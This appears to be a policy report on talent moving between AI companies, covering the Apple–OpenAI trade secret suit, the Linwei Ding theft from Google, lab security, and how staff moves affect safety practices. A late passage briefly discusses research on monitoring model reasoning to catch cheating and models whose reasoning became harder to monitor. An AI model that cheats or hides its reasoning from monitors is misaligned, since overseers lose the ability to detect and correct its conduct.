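OpenAI replied in August in *Apple is getting this wrong* (2026) that it neither had nor wanted Apple's trade secrets. It said Tan had always told his team not to use other companies' confidential information. The post did not address the alleged requests for parts and prototypes. In a later court filing, OpenAI accused Apple of treating ordinary job interviews as misappropriation.

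OpenAI answered more specifically about Liu, publishing messages in which a former colleague at Apple asked him for help after he had left. In January the two were still transferring files from Liu's personal iCloud account to Apple, and Liu told the colleague to keep the account connected if he needed more time. In February the colleague asked Liu to explain a piece of engineering that he only vaguely remembered. On March 5, Liu told a group at Apple which folder to look in and whom to contact. One of them then called the exchange "highly irregular" and asked to be taken off the thread.

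These messages make it more plausible that Liu had innocent reasons for dealing with Apple's information after he left, but they don't explain most of what Apple alleges. No one asks him to download Apple's files in the published messages, and the colleague in them is not Peng. Apple says Liu discovered on February 9 that he could still get into its network storage, several days before the colleague's February request.

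The messages are also rare direct evidence of know-how flowing back to a company that lost an employee, a pattern the semiconductor study inferred from patent citations. For more than a month, an OpenAI engineer answered Apple's questions about Apple's products. He seems to have done so out of friendship, and at least one person on each side enjoyed the exchange.

OpenAI also complained that Apple had relied on unauthorized monitoring of Liu's personal messages. Liu's own words give that some support. On January 27 he warned the colleague to sign his iMessage account out of an Apple laptop because messages about his new company might appear there. Apple could therefore have seen private messages without breaking into anything, and Liu knew that it might, but whether Apple was entitled to read them is a separate dispute.

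The companies also disagree about whether Apple warned OpenAI. Apple said in its complaint that it wrote to OpenAI in February and never got a response. OpenAI answered that Apple's outside lawyer had confused two Asian surnames and emailed the wrong person. The published emails match neither account. On February 23 the lawyer, Gabriel Gross, wrote to OpenAI's general counsel, Che Chang, about former Apple employees who had kept its information, and asked when he could discuss an attached letter. Thirteen minutes later Gross sent Chang a second message, thanking him for a phone call they had never had. That message was meant for a former Apple employee named Wang.

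Chang wrote to Apple's in-house lawyers that Gross was lying about the call, and asked whether Gross really represented the company. Gross apologized the next day. Only his second message had failed to arrive, and the emails that OpenAI published include no reply to the first. But Apple did not follow up either, and OpenAI says Apple never raised the suit's specific accusations before filing.

This dispute matters because a letter about particular employees puts the company that receives it on notice, and the company will then find it harder to plead ignorance if it does nothing. Sending one is therefore among the least expensive steps a former employer can take, provided the letter reaches the right person and explains the problem.

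### The October hearing and OpenAI's promise

On August 3 Apple asked for a preliminary injunction, an order that would apply until the trial. It would bar OpenAI from obtaining or using Apple's trade secrets, make OpenAI preserve evidence and return any Apple material, and let Apple's experts inspect OpenAI's devices and accounts. Apple said OpenAI had already accepted three of five proposed terms, 9to5Mac reported. Apple also claimed that at least 11 more former employees had kept or used its information, according to Law360's *Apple Says Even More OpenAI Workers Stole Trade Secrets*. With Liu and Tan, that makes at least 13 people, or about 3% of those who had moved to OpenAI.

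Judge Edward Davila ruled first on what evidence OpenAI had to hand over early. His order of October 13, described in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Ordered to Respond to Expedited Discovery in Apple Trade Secrets Suit* (2026), covered:

- copies of devices that the defendants had already collected for the case
- the guides, scripts and checklists that OpenAI used when interviewing Apple candidates for its hardware group
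- all LINE conversations between Liu and Peng since the start of 2026
- depositions (sworn questioning before trial) of Liu, Tan and Peng, with a further one of the companies themselves.

Davila refused to speed up the production of all OpenAI's research on metal finishes, power management and batteries. He also put off every request that used the phrase "Apple Originated Information", which he called amorphous, until Apple defined it better. OpenAI had argued that Apple wanted to rummage through a competitor's files. Davila thought this argument was "not entirely frivolous", although he noted that Apple had already given the defendants a preliminary list of its secrets.

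Apple's forensic expert concluded that Liu had used a secret Apple file in March 2026 and had told Peng in June to have Apple devices "restored", which could erase evidence. The defense's forensic expert reported no sign that Liu had used such a file with any AI platform, which leaves open whether he used one in another way. Davila did not decide which expert was right, but he accepted that logs and similar traces might disappear if Apple had to wait.

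At a hearing the next day, the judge said he was "highly likely" to grant an injunction against the use of Apple's information by its former employees, according to Claims Journal's *Apple-OpenAI Judge Says He's 'Likely' to Side With iPhone Maker* (2026). He was doubtful about letting Apple inspect every device that might contain its secrets, which he called a "huge ask". Apple's lawyer answered that OpenAI did not have "400 bad apples", only a few, and that Apple would limit inspections to a small number of people.

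OpenAI then offered not to use the disputed information while the case continued (AppleInsider, *OpenAI swears it won't use the Apple trade secrets*, 2026). It also agreed to have forensic copies made of 14 employees' devices (Levytam, *OpenAI Agrees Not to Use Allegedly Stolen Apple Trade Secrets*, 2026). AppleInsider was unfair to suggest in its headline that OpenAI had seemed to admit having the secrets. A company that has none loses nothing by promising not to use them, and the promise might spare it a damaging order shortly before it launched a product and sold shares to the public.

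It is not clear whether Davila issued the injunction. On November 27 an Apple spokesperson said that OpenAI "has already been ordered to stop using Apple's confidential information". But the article that carried the statement, Inquisitr's *OpenAI countersues Apple, says 400 workers left iPhone maker to join it* (2026), otherwise describes the injunction only as something Apple had requested, and gives no terms for any order. Davila may have turned OpenAI's well-documented promise into an order, as judges often do when one side agrees to much of what the other wants. Apple's statement would then be accurate even though Davila had made no finding that OpenAI took anything.

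A ban on using the disputed information would let OpenAI keep its 400 recruits and continue developing its device. But such an order would be only as clear as its list of secrets, so Davila's criticism of Apple's definition matters. At the end of October he ordered OpenAI to give Apple more detail about its recruiting and its employees' use of devices, according to AppleInsider's *Judge grants yet more of Apple's requests for OpenAI information* (2026). The trial is due to start on July 19, 2027.

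### OpenAI's counterclaims

On the day of the October hearing, OpenAI in turn accused Apple of benefiting from stolen OpenAI information. It said that an employee who had left Apple for OpenAI and then returned had sent more than a hundred confidential files about an unreleased device to his personal accounts and presented OpenAI's product plans to senior Apple executives. Apple said it had found no evidence of this and has policies against using other companies' confidential information.

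OpenAI formalized the accusation in counterclaims on November 27. In the filing, quoted in Shultz (2026), *Apple and OpenAI Accuse Each Other of Stealing Trade Secrets*, OpenAI calls the man "Employee X" and says he took "dozens" of documents. That is fewer than the hundred or more files in the October account, perhaps because some of those were not secret. OpenAI speculates that he may have joined the company to steal the documents, though taking them would be misappropriation whatever his motive. His six-month stay fits OpenAI's theory, but it also fits a man who disliked the job and wanted his old one back.

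OpenAI's other counterclaims allege that Apple encourages employees to do company work through their personal iCloud and iMessage accounts, then makes it hard to separate work data from personal data when they leave. OpenAI calls this a "trap" because almost anyone who leaves will still have some Apple information, so Apple can accuse whichever of them it likes. It also says that Apple threatens suppliers that work with both companies and wants to frighten its remaining staff out of leaving, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Countersues Apple for Stealing Trade Secrets* (2026). Apple denies trying to suppress competition.

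Liu's messages are consistent with part of the "trap" claim, because he was still moving work files out of a personal iCloud account after he had left. Apple replies that its case is about deliberate theft, not files that people kept by accident. That distinction is right, and most of Apple's detailed claims describe deliberate acts, such as asking a candidate to bring a battery to an interview. Shultz similarly found OpenAI's general complaint believable but its defense of Tan and Liu unpersuasive.

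Each company has reasons to argue for a rule that would hurt it in the other half of the case. Holding Apple liable for what Employee X brought back would make it easier to hold OpenAI liable for what Liu brought. If OpenAI can argue that files in personal accounts prove little, Apple can argue the same. Both companies also face sworn questioning about their own hiring, which gives them a reason to settle, as Uber and Waymo did, before 2027.

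### The new employer's own conduct

Lin dismissed xAI's suit because it did not describe wrongdoing by OpenAI. Apple alleged much more about OpenAI's conduct. The table lists each company's allegations.

| | xAI against OpenAI | Apple against OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| What interviewers asked for | A presentation by Li and an account of his past projects | Slides, design files, prototypes and parts from Apple products |
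| Use of inside knowledge in interviews | That OpenAI knew it was behind in methods that Li understood | That former Apple managers used code names to ask about unannounced products |
| Senior managers | That OpenAI's engineers learned secrets from Li while recruiting him | That the chief hardware officer ran interviews and advised recruits on leaving |
| After the move | Li never worked at OpenAI, by its account | That Liu downloaded Apple's files while employed at OpenAI |
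| Other routes | Source code said to have left with employees | Suppliers whom OpenAI misled or questioned |

The first row shows why Lin's reasoning does not settle Apple's case. OpenAI's alleged request for slides would probably not be enough on its own, because a presentation about past work is close to what she called routine. A request for prototypes is different because they belong to Apple, and a candidate still employed there has no right to show an unreleased one to a competitor. If Tan asked about a project by its secret code name, that would suggest he knew the answer was confidential and would help Apple prove knowledge, which xAI could not do.

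Liu's position adds another route to liability, because an employer can be responsible for what its employees do in the course of their work, even if no manager told them to. If Liu used an Apple file in March to design something for OpenAI, Apple would need to show that he used the file and did so for his job, but not that Tan had asked him to. xAI could not make that argument about Li if he never started work at OpenAI.

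Some of the conduct Apple complains about is probably lawful on its own. Employees generally do not have to tell an employer where they are going, and they can refuse to sign new papers when they leave. According to its own complaint, Apple promptly walks some departing staff out of the building, so they have ordinary reasons to keep quiet. But a judge may view advice to keep quiet or refuse to sign differently if it went to people who were copying files at the time. In the PepsiCo case, Redmond's lack of candor helped persuade the court to keep him out of his new job.

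OpenAI asked Davila to dismiss the suit, and he was still considering the request in October. Lin sits in the same federal district, but her ruling does not bind him. Her reasoning is OpenAI's best argument against the claims about presentations, but Davila could easily reach a different result without disagreeing with her, because Apple also makes allegations about parts.

### What a job interview can pass on

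An interviewer may ask what a candidate worked on, which part was hers, how she approached a difficult problem and why she preferred one method to another. She can usually answer from published work and from her general skill, which belongs to her. Lin's ruling was sensible because a candidate can hardly demonstrate that skill without discussing her past work, and employers who couldn't ask about it would have to choose engineers by their diplomas.

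A laboratory can ask a job candidate how she would find out why a model's error had suddenly jumped during training, but it would take a serious risk by asking for details her employer has kept secret. These include which setting fixed the problem in the employer's latest run, unannounced models, the exact mixture of training data and lists of failed experiments.

An employer can be liable for hearing a trade secret in an interview even if it never uses it, because improperly acquiring a secret is itself misappropriation. Employers can lower this risk with little effort by telling candidates in writing not to disclose anything confidential, stopping those who start to, and keeping candidates' former colleagues from running the technical questioning. Apple says it has seen no sign that OpenAI took meaningful precautions of this kind. The interview guides that Davila ordered OpenAI to produce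 should help show whether it did.

Even careful interviews pass on some know-how. A candidate who looks unimpressed by an approach may reveal that her laboratory has tried it and given up. If a company interviews 20 people from one competitor, their combined answers can show which methods the competitor is pursuing, even if each candidate stays within the rules. Candidates also learn from the questions what the interviewer's company is working on, and most of them will stay with their current employers.

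The statistical studies would miss all of this, because a person who interviews but does not move never appears in data on job changes. Nobody knows how much AI laboratories learn this way. Interviews probably matter most for learning which line of research is worth pursuing, which a candidate can convey in a sentence, and least for gaining the skill to carry it out.

### Device secrets and training methods

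Apple's case is mostly about circuit boards, metal finishes, batteries and suppliers. Its complaint mentions AI only briefly, in references to data on fitting machine learning into devices and to "AI-related materials" that some departing employees allegedly emailed to themselves. The jury's decision in 2027 will therefore provide little evidence about whether one laboratory has learned from another how to train models.

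A ruling on what interviewers may ask for would also apply when OpenAI recruits model researchers from competitors. For these researchers, the closest equivalent of bringing a circuit board to an interview would be bringing a chart of an unpublished training run or a page of settings. Few would need to bring a chart, however, because they can draw it from memory on a whiteboard.

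## Insider theft and what it shows about lab security

In the best-documented theft by an employee of an AI developer, Linwei Ding, also known as Leon Ding, copied confidential files from Google. He joined the company in 2019 and wrote software that helped graphics processors run machine learning efficiently in its data centers. On May 21, 2022, he began uploading the material to a personal Google Cloud account. According to the US Department of Justice's *Indictment* (2024), he copied text from Google's files into the Apple Notes program on his work laptop, turned the notes into PDFs and uploaded those from Google's own network. Google's software for monitoring and logging data transfers did not catch the uploads, which went on for almost a year.

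Prosecutors first accused a former Google engineer of taking more than 500 files. In February 2025 the US Department of Justice raised the count to more than 1,000. The jury heard evidence about more than 2,000 pages. These covered the architecture of Google's own AI chips, its systems built on graphics processors, a custom network card, and the software that makes thousands of chips work together as one supercomputer, according to the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty Of Economic Espionage*. Prosecutors did not accuse him of taking model weights or a recipe for training a particular model.

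Within weeks of the first upload, the head of a young Chinese company called Rongshu offered Ding a job as chief technology officer at about $14,800 a month, plus a bonus and stock. By May 2023 he had founded his own company in Shanghai, Zhisuan, which proposed to build software for managing AI supercomputers. MiraclePlus, a Chinese startup investor, agreed to fund it for a 7% stake. That November Ding sent a document to a Zhisuan chat group. It mentioned experience with Google's platform and included the line "we just need to replicate and upgrade it".

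### Nineteen months to detection

On December 2, 2023, Linwei Ding uploaded more files, this time to a second personal account, and Google noticed. He told an investigator that he wanted a record of his own work and did not intend to leave. On December 8 he signed a statement that he had searched his devices and accounts and destroyed every copy of Google's information. He did not mention the earlier uploads or his two Chinese affiliations, and Google took no further action at the time. The US Department of Justice's *Chinese National Residing in California Arrested for Theft* recounts that he was in China that day while a colleague scanned his badge at the door of his American office.

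Prosecutors showed at trial that he downloaded the stolen secrets to his own computer less than two weeks before he resigned on December 26. When he did so, he had already signed a statement swearing that he no longer had them. He had also booked a one-way flight to Beijing for January 7.

Around December 29, Google learned that Ding had presented himself as Zhisuan's chief executive at an investor conference in Beijing. It locked his laptop, searched his network history and found the uploads from 2022 and 2023. The FBI carried out its first search on January 6, the day before his flight.

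More than 19 months had passed since the first upload, and nearly eight since the last of that series. The evidence had been in Google's records the whole time. Logs let a company reconstruct a theft quickly once it knows whose activity to check, but in this case, as with Levandowski's downloads, something other than the logs raised the suspicion.

Google's best missed opportunity came on December 8, when its investigators had just caught Ding sending confidential files to a personal account. A search of his earlier transfers would probably have exposed him before the download to his own computer. But plenty of employees at a very large company copy work to personal accounts for harmless reasons. Google also had most of the ordinary precautions, including two-factor logins, badge checks and limits on who could open sensitive documents. Ding could open those documents because he needed them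 for his job.

Both thefts came to light in the end, so they are poor evidence of how long an average theft goes unnoticed.

### The verdict, the sentence and the sanctions

On January 29, 2026, after an 11-day trial, a federal jury in San Francisco convicted Ding on seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage. Economic espionage requires that the thief intend or know that the theft will benefit a foreign government. Ding's lawyer had told the jury that he never used the files, passed them on or tried to sell them, according to Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer’s Intent* (2026).

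Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer's conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) reported that Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the espionage counts on August 20 but upheld the theft counts. He found no sign that Ding's colleagues in China had government ties or that Ding meant to give secrets to officials. He thought the evidence suggested only that by late 2023 Ding had "developed an intent to make money off the Chinese government", according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026). Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial* reported that he also called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble". That reflects badly on security at AI companies, because a careful thief working for an intelligence service could presumably go unnoticed for longer than the 19 months Ding did at Google.

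Ding faced up to ten years in prison for each theft count. On September 1 Chhabria sentenced him to one year minus a day, two years of supervised release and nearly $190,000 in restitution. *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (Miller, 2026) put the fine at $2,500, while *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (Business Today, 2026) put it at $25,000. The defense had asked for three months of home confinement and no restitution, arguing that Google had suffered no actual loss (MLex, *Ex-Google engineer seeks home confinement in trade secrets case*, 2026). Federal sentencing guidelines for theft depend heavily on money lost, and the value of a secret that nobody has yet used is hard to estimate. Levandowski got a longer sentence for stealing a single status document. Ding is appealing his conviction.

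The government then targeted Ding's financial backing. On October 19 it imposed sanctions on Zhisuan, MiraclePlus, two of MiraclePlus's funds and a company that one of the funds owns, under a 2023 law against foreigners who take part in or benefit from significant theft of American trade secrets. Americans may not invest in them or buy significant amounts of their debt, according to China Money Network's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026). The sanctions may hurt an investor with many other startups more than a year in prison hurt Ding. They also give other investors a reason to ask founders where their technology came from.

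### Security designed around weights

Most expert advice on laboratory security has concentrated on weights. The standard reference, *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) by Sella Nevo and colleagues at the research organization RAND, lists 38 ways to steal weights and defines five levels of security by the kind of attacker each could probably stop. Level 3 is meant to stop criminal gangs and insiders. Level 5 is meant to stop the highest-priority operations of the most capable states, and RAND judged it out of reach at the time without help from national security agencies. RAND advised companies to keep weights on a few closely monitored systems, cut the number of people with access and set up insider-threat programs.

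In *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), the consultancy Gladstone AI concluded from interviews with laboratory staff and security specialists that the leading companies could not keep out a determined state. The report relied largely on unnamed sources, so outsiders cannot check much of it, but the companies concede a good deal of its conclusion in their own policies.

Anthropic tightened its security in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. It reported more than 100 controls, including a rule that two people must approve access to weights and limits on how much data can leave the systems that hold them. Days earlier, it had clarified that its security standard did not have to stop "sophisticated insiders", meaning people who have, or can get, standing access to systems that process weights. Anthropic stated this exclusion openly, but it is a large one, because insiders with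 legitimate access are the hardest to stop. When Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026, it separated what it would do alone from what it thought the whole industry should do, and cited RAND's doubts about level 5 as a reason.

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, has stricter provisions on insiders. The companies that signed its security chapter, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, agreed to protect unreleased models from insiders and to run background checks on people who could gain access to the weights. Meta declined to sign the code.

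These defenses work because almost nobody needs a copy of the weights. A researcher can run, test and further train a model through software that never gives her one, so the company can restrict access to the file without stopping her work. But she has to understand the training methods to improve them, and she can take that knowledge with her when she leaves.

Size also affects how easily a theft can be detected. Suppose the weights fill one terabyte and the company allows one gigabyte an hour to leave the system. Copying them would take 1,000 hours, or about six weeks, which would give the security team a good chance of noticing. A page of training settings might take up five kilobytes and could be copied in a fraction of a second, or the thief could simply photograph it. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in March 2025 that some secrets worth $100 million came down to a few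 lines of code. Ding took far more than a few lines and still got the material past Google's monitoring.

### Measures that could protect methods, and what they cost

Companies can divide information among teams so that each departure reveals less. The Financial Times reported in July 2025 that OpenAI had done this and called it "tenting". Only people admitted to a project could discuss it, even in shared office space, and OpenAI also kept some technology on computers with no internet connection. If a lab's researchers work in five sealed teams, a competitor that hires one of them learns perhaps a fifth of what it otherwise would.

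Restricting information to separate teams slows research. A team that does not know about another team's failed experiment may repeat it, and a useful method may stay with one team while another struggles without it. A company can also divide a large training run only so far, since somebody has to combine everyone's methods into one model. The people who do this know the most, and competitors will offer them the most money.

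Exit procedures are cheaper. A company can prevent careless mistakes by closing accounts on the last day, collecting laptops and reminding people of their duties. Ding's case suggests that a signed statement offers little protection unless somebody checks it. A stronger procedure is to search the past two years of file transfers whenever someone with sensitive access resigns. This would have exposed Ding within days, even if Google had never heard about the Beijing conference.

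Such searches mostly flag innocent people. Suppose 1,000 people with sensitive access leave in a year and ten of them have taken files. A check that flags nine of the ten and 5% of everyone else will flag about 59 people, roughly five out of six of them innocent. The company can manage this by treating a flag as a reason to ask a question. If it treats flags as accusations, honest staff will suffer, and they may reasonably fear that managers will use the searches against people they want to punish.

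Garden leave, or a paid notice period, leaves researchers idle. Business Insider reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind was keeping some British staff on full pay for up to a year before they could join a competitor. Nando de Freitas, a former DeepMind research director who had moved to Microsoft, said publicly that people wrote to him in despair about these contracts. Garden leave protects a secret only until others find the method. If a competitor would have worked it out alone in four months, the other eight months of a year's leave keep a skilled person at home without protecting that secret. Even with a salary, a year away from a field that changes quickly is a serious loss for the worker. The wait also keeps her skill from competitors, which supporters of free movement object to.

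Vetting before hiring would probably not have stopped Ding, who began copying files three years after he joined. Repeated checks during employment have a better chance of catching such conduct. He was leading one Chinese company, negotiating with another and pitching to investors, although his contract forbade outside work in Google's line of business. Asking staff with sensitive access to declare outside jobs every year, and checking their answers against company registers, would cost little but intrude somewhat on their privacy.

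Checks that single out people by nationality have much greater drawbacks. The research group MacroPolo found that about 38% of leading AI researchers working at American institutions in 2022 had taken their first degree in China, slightly more than had taken it in the United States. Suspicion of the whole group would affect a large part of the workforce that American laboratories depend on. In April 2025 Chhabria said he "can't shake the feeling" that prosecutors would not have charged Ding if another country had been involved, according to Law360's *USA v. Ding*. The Justice Department had already closed its China Initiative, a program against Chinese economic espionage, in 2022 after critics said it encouraged bias.

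A company's public statements can lead researchers to leave. The physicist Yao Shunyu left Anthropic for Google DeepMind in 2025 and attributed about 40% of his decision to statements in which Anthropic had treated China as an adversary. Such a departure takes know-how to a competitor, which is what the lab was trying to prevent.

A hiring company can also check recruits, by asking them to certify that they have kept nothing from their old employer and by keeping them, for a few months, off the problem they worked on there. It is often better placed than the old employer to notice a suspicious file arriving. But a company that hired someone to solve a problem will not want to keep him away from it, and recent rulings have given it little reason to look closely. No one makes these checks when an employee is founding his own company, as Ding was.

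### Researchers who leave for China

Most cross-border moves break no law. Wu Yonghui, who had spent 17 years at Google, joined TikTok's owner, ByteDance, in early 2025 to lead its basic AI research. A different Yao Shunyu, formerly a researcher at OpenAI, became chief scientist for AI at the Chinese company Tencent that December. Neither faces any public accusation of taking files.

American law already restricts such moves in the chip industry. Since October 2022, American citizens and permanent residents have needed a license to help make advanced chips in China, and many left Chinese chip companies as a result. The United States has no comparable restriction on people who know how to train models. One would be difficult to write, because the knowledge is widely held and much of it is public, and it would not bind Chinese citizens who had returned home.

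China also trains many researchers itself. Amy Zegart and Emerson Johnston of Stanford's Hoover Institution examined the careers of more than 200 people who had worked on DeepSeek's papers. More than half had never left China to study or work, and about a quarter had spent time at an American institution. DeepSeek's success therefore owes much less to people leaving American laboratories than to Chinese universities, although career data cannot rule out that a few who returned taught the others something important.

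### China's review of Meta's purchase of Manus

China's government also worries about losing know-how. Manus makes an AI agent that does tasks such as browsing the web and writing reports. Its parent, Butterfly Effect, had offices in Beijing and Wuhan until the summer of 2025, when it became a Singapore company and laid off staff in China. Meta bought it that December for more than $2 billion.

On April 27, 2026, China's main economic planning agency prohibited Meta's purchase of Manus and told the parties to withdraw. The order was one line long, according to ABC News' *China blocks Meta from acquiring AI startup Manus*, so outsiders can only guess at the reasons. *The Meta-Manus deal* (Zhou, 2026) suggests several: Manus had developed its technology largely in China, it held data connected with China, and its move to Singapore looked like an attempt to escape regulation. MLex's *China's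 block of Meta-Manus deal underscores higher bar for cross-border tech deals* (2026) adds that Beijing now explicitly treats technical talent as a matter of national security. The order appears to be the first disclosed case in which China both blocked a deal and told the companies to undo it under security review rules that took effect in 2021.

China's rules suit this purpose better than American merger law does because they define control to include the ability to influence a company's personnel or technology, even with a small shareholding. A license-and-hire deal for a Chinese startup might therefore count as control, whereas American agencies are still arguing over whether employees are assets. China can also restrict the people themselves: Manus executives reportedly could not leave the country during the review, according to The Online Citizen's *China blocks Meta’s US$2B Manus acquisition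 amid intensifying AI rivalry* (2026). No American agency could do that to an engineer it did not suspect of a crime.

Undoing the deal took about four months. Meta shut Manus staff out of its internal data systems at the start of June (The Business Times, *Meta starts unwinding Singapore-based Manus deal by splitting operations, data*, 2026). In August, Manus told some users that it would delete data they had generated since Meta acquired the company on December 29 (ChinaTechNews, *Facebook parent Meta to unwind US$2 billion Manus AI deal*, 2026). By early September, Manus was independent again under its original founders (TechNode, *Manus resumes independent operations after Meta deal collapses*, 2026).

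The two companies had been together for about five months before Meta closed off its systems, long enough for Meta's engineers to learn how Manus built its agent and for Manus staff to learn about Meta's plans. A government can reverse a payment and delete a database, but it cannot remove any knowledge the two groups gained. The order did keep the founders and their future work out of Meta, and judging by other acquihires, that was most of what Meta wanted to buy.

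### Whether secrecy buys time

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known case for stricter secrecy in *Situational Awareness* (2024). He argued that unpublished methods would soon be worth as much as having ten to 100 times more computing power, and that laboratories were guarding them about as well as an ordinary startup would. He saw a lead as a margin of safety, because a developer two years ahead can stop for six months to fix a model that behaves dangerously, whereas one two months ahead will be tempted to press on. On this view, losing that margin would do far more harm than tents and notice periods do.

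Leaked training methods matter especially where chips are scarce. If a method cuts the computing power needed to train a model to a tenth, a company with a tenth of the computing power can build the same model, so a leak can cancel out export controls on chips.

But secrets also spread without theft or job moves, as the three-month lag that Raschka estimated for open-weight models suggests, and restrictions on staff cannot keep a method secret for much longer than competitors need to find it themselves. A secret is also only as safe as the least secure laboratory that knows it. Google DeepMind's safety framework similarly warns that one company's security precautions lose much of their value if others do not match them.

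Suppose four laboratories have found the same method, and each has a 20% chance of losing it to theft or loose talk in a given year. The chance that at least one of them loses it is 59%. If one laboratory halves its risk, at considerable burden to its researchers, the chance falls only to 54%. If all four do so, it falls to 34%. One company's caution therefore does little to delay the spread of a method that its competitors also have, and much more to delay the spread of one that it alone has discovered.

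Extra time also helps safety only if somebody uses it for safety work. If a laboratory gains three months and uses them to train a larger model, it extends its lead, but the researchers have lost freedom with no benefit to the public. Aschenbrenner's argument depends on a developer that would actually slow down, and outsiders cannot easily enforce a company's promise to do so.

Weights deserve the strictest protection because a thief who has the file avoids the cost of the training run, which a competitor that discovers the same methods still has to pay. Controls on weights also interfere least with people's work and careers. The case for restricting methods is strong when a discovery is new and known to only one company, but it weakens month by month. A laboratory could therefore keep a new method within a small team at first and share it with the rest of the staff once competitors have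 evidently caught up. Notice periods could also depend on how recently a person saw sensitive work, so that someone who last saw it six months ago could start a new job at once.

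## What staff moves do to safety practices and open disagreement

Safety researchers face the same notice periods and sealed-off projects as other staff, and some say that secrecy rules have kept them from warning the public. The evidence consists of resignation letters, leaked contracts, settled lawsuits, and the careers of a few well-known people. Such cases can show that something is possible but not how common it is. Most of the accounts also come from former employees with a complaint or companies defending themselves.

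### Methods that moved with researchers

In the best-known example, a group left OpenAI around the end of 2020 to start Anthropic, a company more focused on safety. Dario Amodei, OpenAI's vice president of research, and his sister Daniela, its vice president of safety and policy, led the group. It included Tom Brown, the first author of OpenAI's paper on the language model GPT-3, and Chris Olah, who studied how neural networks work internally.

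Olah's research is the clearest case of a safety method moving with a person. At OpenAI, he and his colleagues traced "circuits", small groups of connected artificial neurons that together detect something in an image, such as a curve. Within a year of Anthropic's founding, his group there was applying the approach to language models. OpenAI published little comparable work on language models until 2023.

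Reinforcement learning from human feedback is a weaker case. People compare pairs of a model's answers, a second model learns to predict their choices, and the first model is trained to score well with the second. Dario Amodei co-wrote the 2017 paper that applied the method to modern neural networks, and Anthropic used it in 2022 to train an assistant. But the paper was public, DeepMind researchers co-wrote it, and OpenAI kept using the method. The method also made chatbots much more useful to customers, so Anthropic's founders brought a commercial skill along with a safety method.

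Jan Leike co-led OpenAI's Superalignment team, which worked on controlling AI systems smarter than people. In May 2024 he joined Anthropic to continue that research, including work on how a weaker supervisor can train a stronger model.

In a later example, staff moved to OpenAI. Korbak, Wang and Balesni write in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* that they started a cross-industry paper on "chain-of-thought monitorability" before they joined the company. The term refers to how well people can catch a model misbehaving by reading the reasoning it writes before it answers. Tomek Korbak had worked at Anthropic, and Mikita Balesni had helped found Apollo Research, which tests models for deception. Both continued the work at OpenAI, where Korbak helped investigate why the reasoning of its Astra models had become harder to monitor. OpenAI had already published a study on catching cheating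 this way, so they strengthened an existing practice.

Safety methods also spread easily without anyone changing jobs. In October 2023 Anthropic published a way of breaking a small language model's internal activity into features that people can interpret. OpenAI and Google DeepMind applied similar techniques to much larger models within a year. In September 2023 Anthropic introduced a policy that requires stronger safeguards as models gain dangerous abilities. OpenAI had a similar policy by that December, and Google DeepMind had one by the following May.

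Laboratories publish much more of their safety work than of their training recipes, so a competitor rarely needs to hire someone to learn a safety method. It may still need people with the skill and time to use the method. It also needs managers who will delay a release when a test goes badly, and a newly hired researcher does not bring the authority to do that.

### Character.AI before and after its founders left

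A startup's leaders do have that authority, so their departure could weaken its safety practices. Character.AI has the most serious record of harm among these cases, but most of the known harm began before Google hired its founders in August 2024. Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old from Florida, died by suicide in February 2024 after months of intense conversations with one of the company's chatbots. Juliana Peralta, a 13-year-old from Colorado whose family also sued, died in November 2023.

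Shazeer and De Freitas left Google after it declined to release their chatbot, and they went on to release a product that teenagers could use. Their company did not hire a head of trust and safety until 2024. In this case, leaving a cautious employer allowed the founders to take more risks.

Character.AI's safeguards became stricter after its founders left. In October 2024, Megan Garcia sued the company over the death of her son, Sewell Setzer, and the same day it announced new protections for minors, including messages that direct users to a suicide prevention line. In December, days after two Texas families sued, it announced a separate model for teenagers. More families sued in September 2025, and the Federal Trade Commission demanded information from Character.AI and other chatbot companies. The next month, the company said it would bar users under 18 from open-ended conversations with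 its chatbots, and the ban took effect in late November.

The timing suggests that lawsuits and regulators did more than the change of leaders. New management may have helped, because the company now depended on its app. But relying more on other companies' models gave it less control over how its chatbots behaved, although it could filter and further train those models.

Character.AI, its founders and Google agreed in January 2026 to settle with families in Florida, Texas, Colorado and New York, on terms they did not disclose. No jury decided whether the chatbots had contributed to the deaths, or whether Google was responsible for a product its new employees had built at another company. Google's inclusion in the settlement still gives other buyers a reason to examine a startup's safety record before hiring its founders.

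Character.AI had made few formal safety promises, but Inflection had made more. In July 2023, Inflection and six other companies promised the White House that they would test models before release and protect model weights. In May 2024, two months after most of its staff had gone to Microsoft, Inflection signed a second set of commitments in Seoul, which included publishing a safety framework by February 2025. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, later listed 12 companies with such frameworks, and Inflection was not among them.

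That omission did little harm, because Inflection was no longer building leading models and Microsoft had separately made the same commitments. If the team had joined a company that had made no such commitments, Inflection's would have applied only to a startup that no longer built leading models. A startup's board could prevent this by making safety testing a condition of the license, since a license can limit how the buyer uses the technology. None of the published terms of these deals includes such a condition.

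### OpenAI's exit agreements

Trade secret law limits what former employees may reveal, but companies can also use contracts to restrict the opinions they express. In May 2024 the press revealed that OpenAI had asked departing employees to promise never to criticize it, and never to mention the promise. Those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who refused to sign, believed he was giving up about 85% of his family's wealth.

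OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said he had not known about the provision and that the company had never taken back anyone's earned shares. Within about a week, OpenAI released most former employees from the promise. Jacob Hilton, one of them, credited the company for this but said people might still fear "being fired and sued for damages", according to The Financial Gazette's *OpenAI employees want protections to speak out on ‘serious risks’ of AI*.

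The exit agreements went far beyond protecting secrets, because they covered even criticism based entirely on public information. They were more effective than a lawsuit would have been, because the company could threaten departing employees' shares in private, without having to prove a case or attract publicity.

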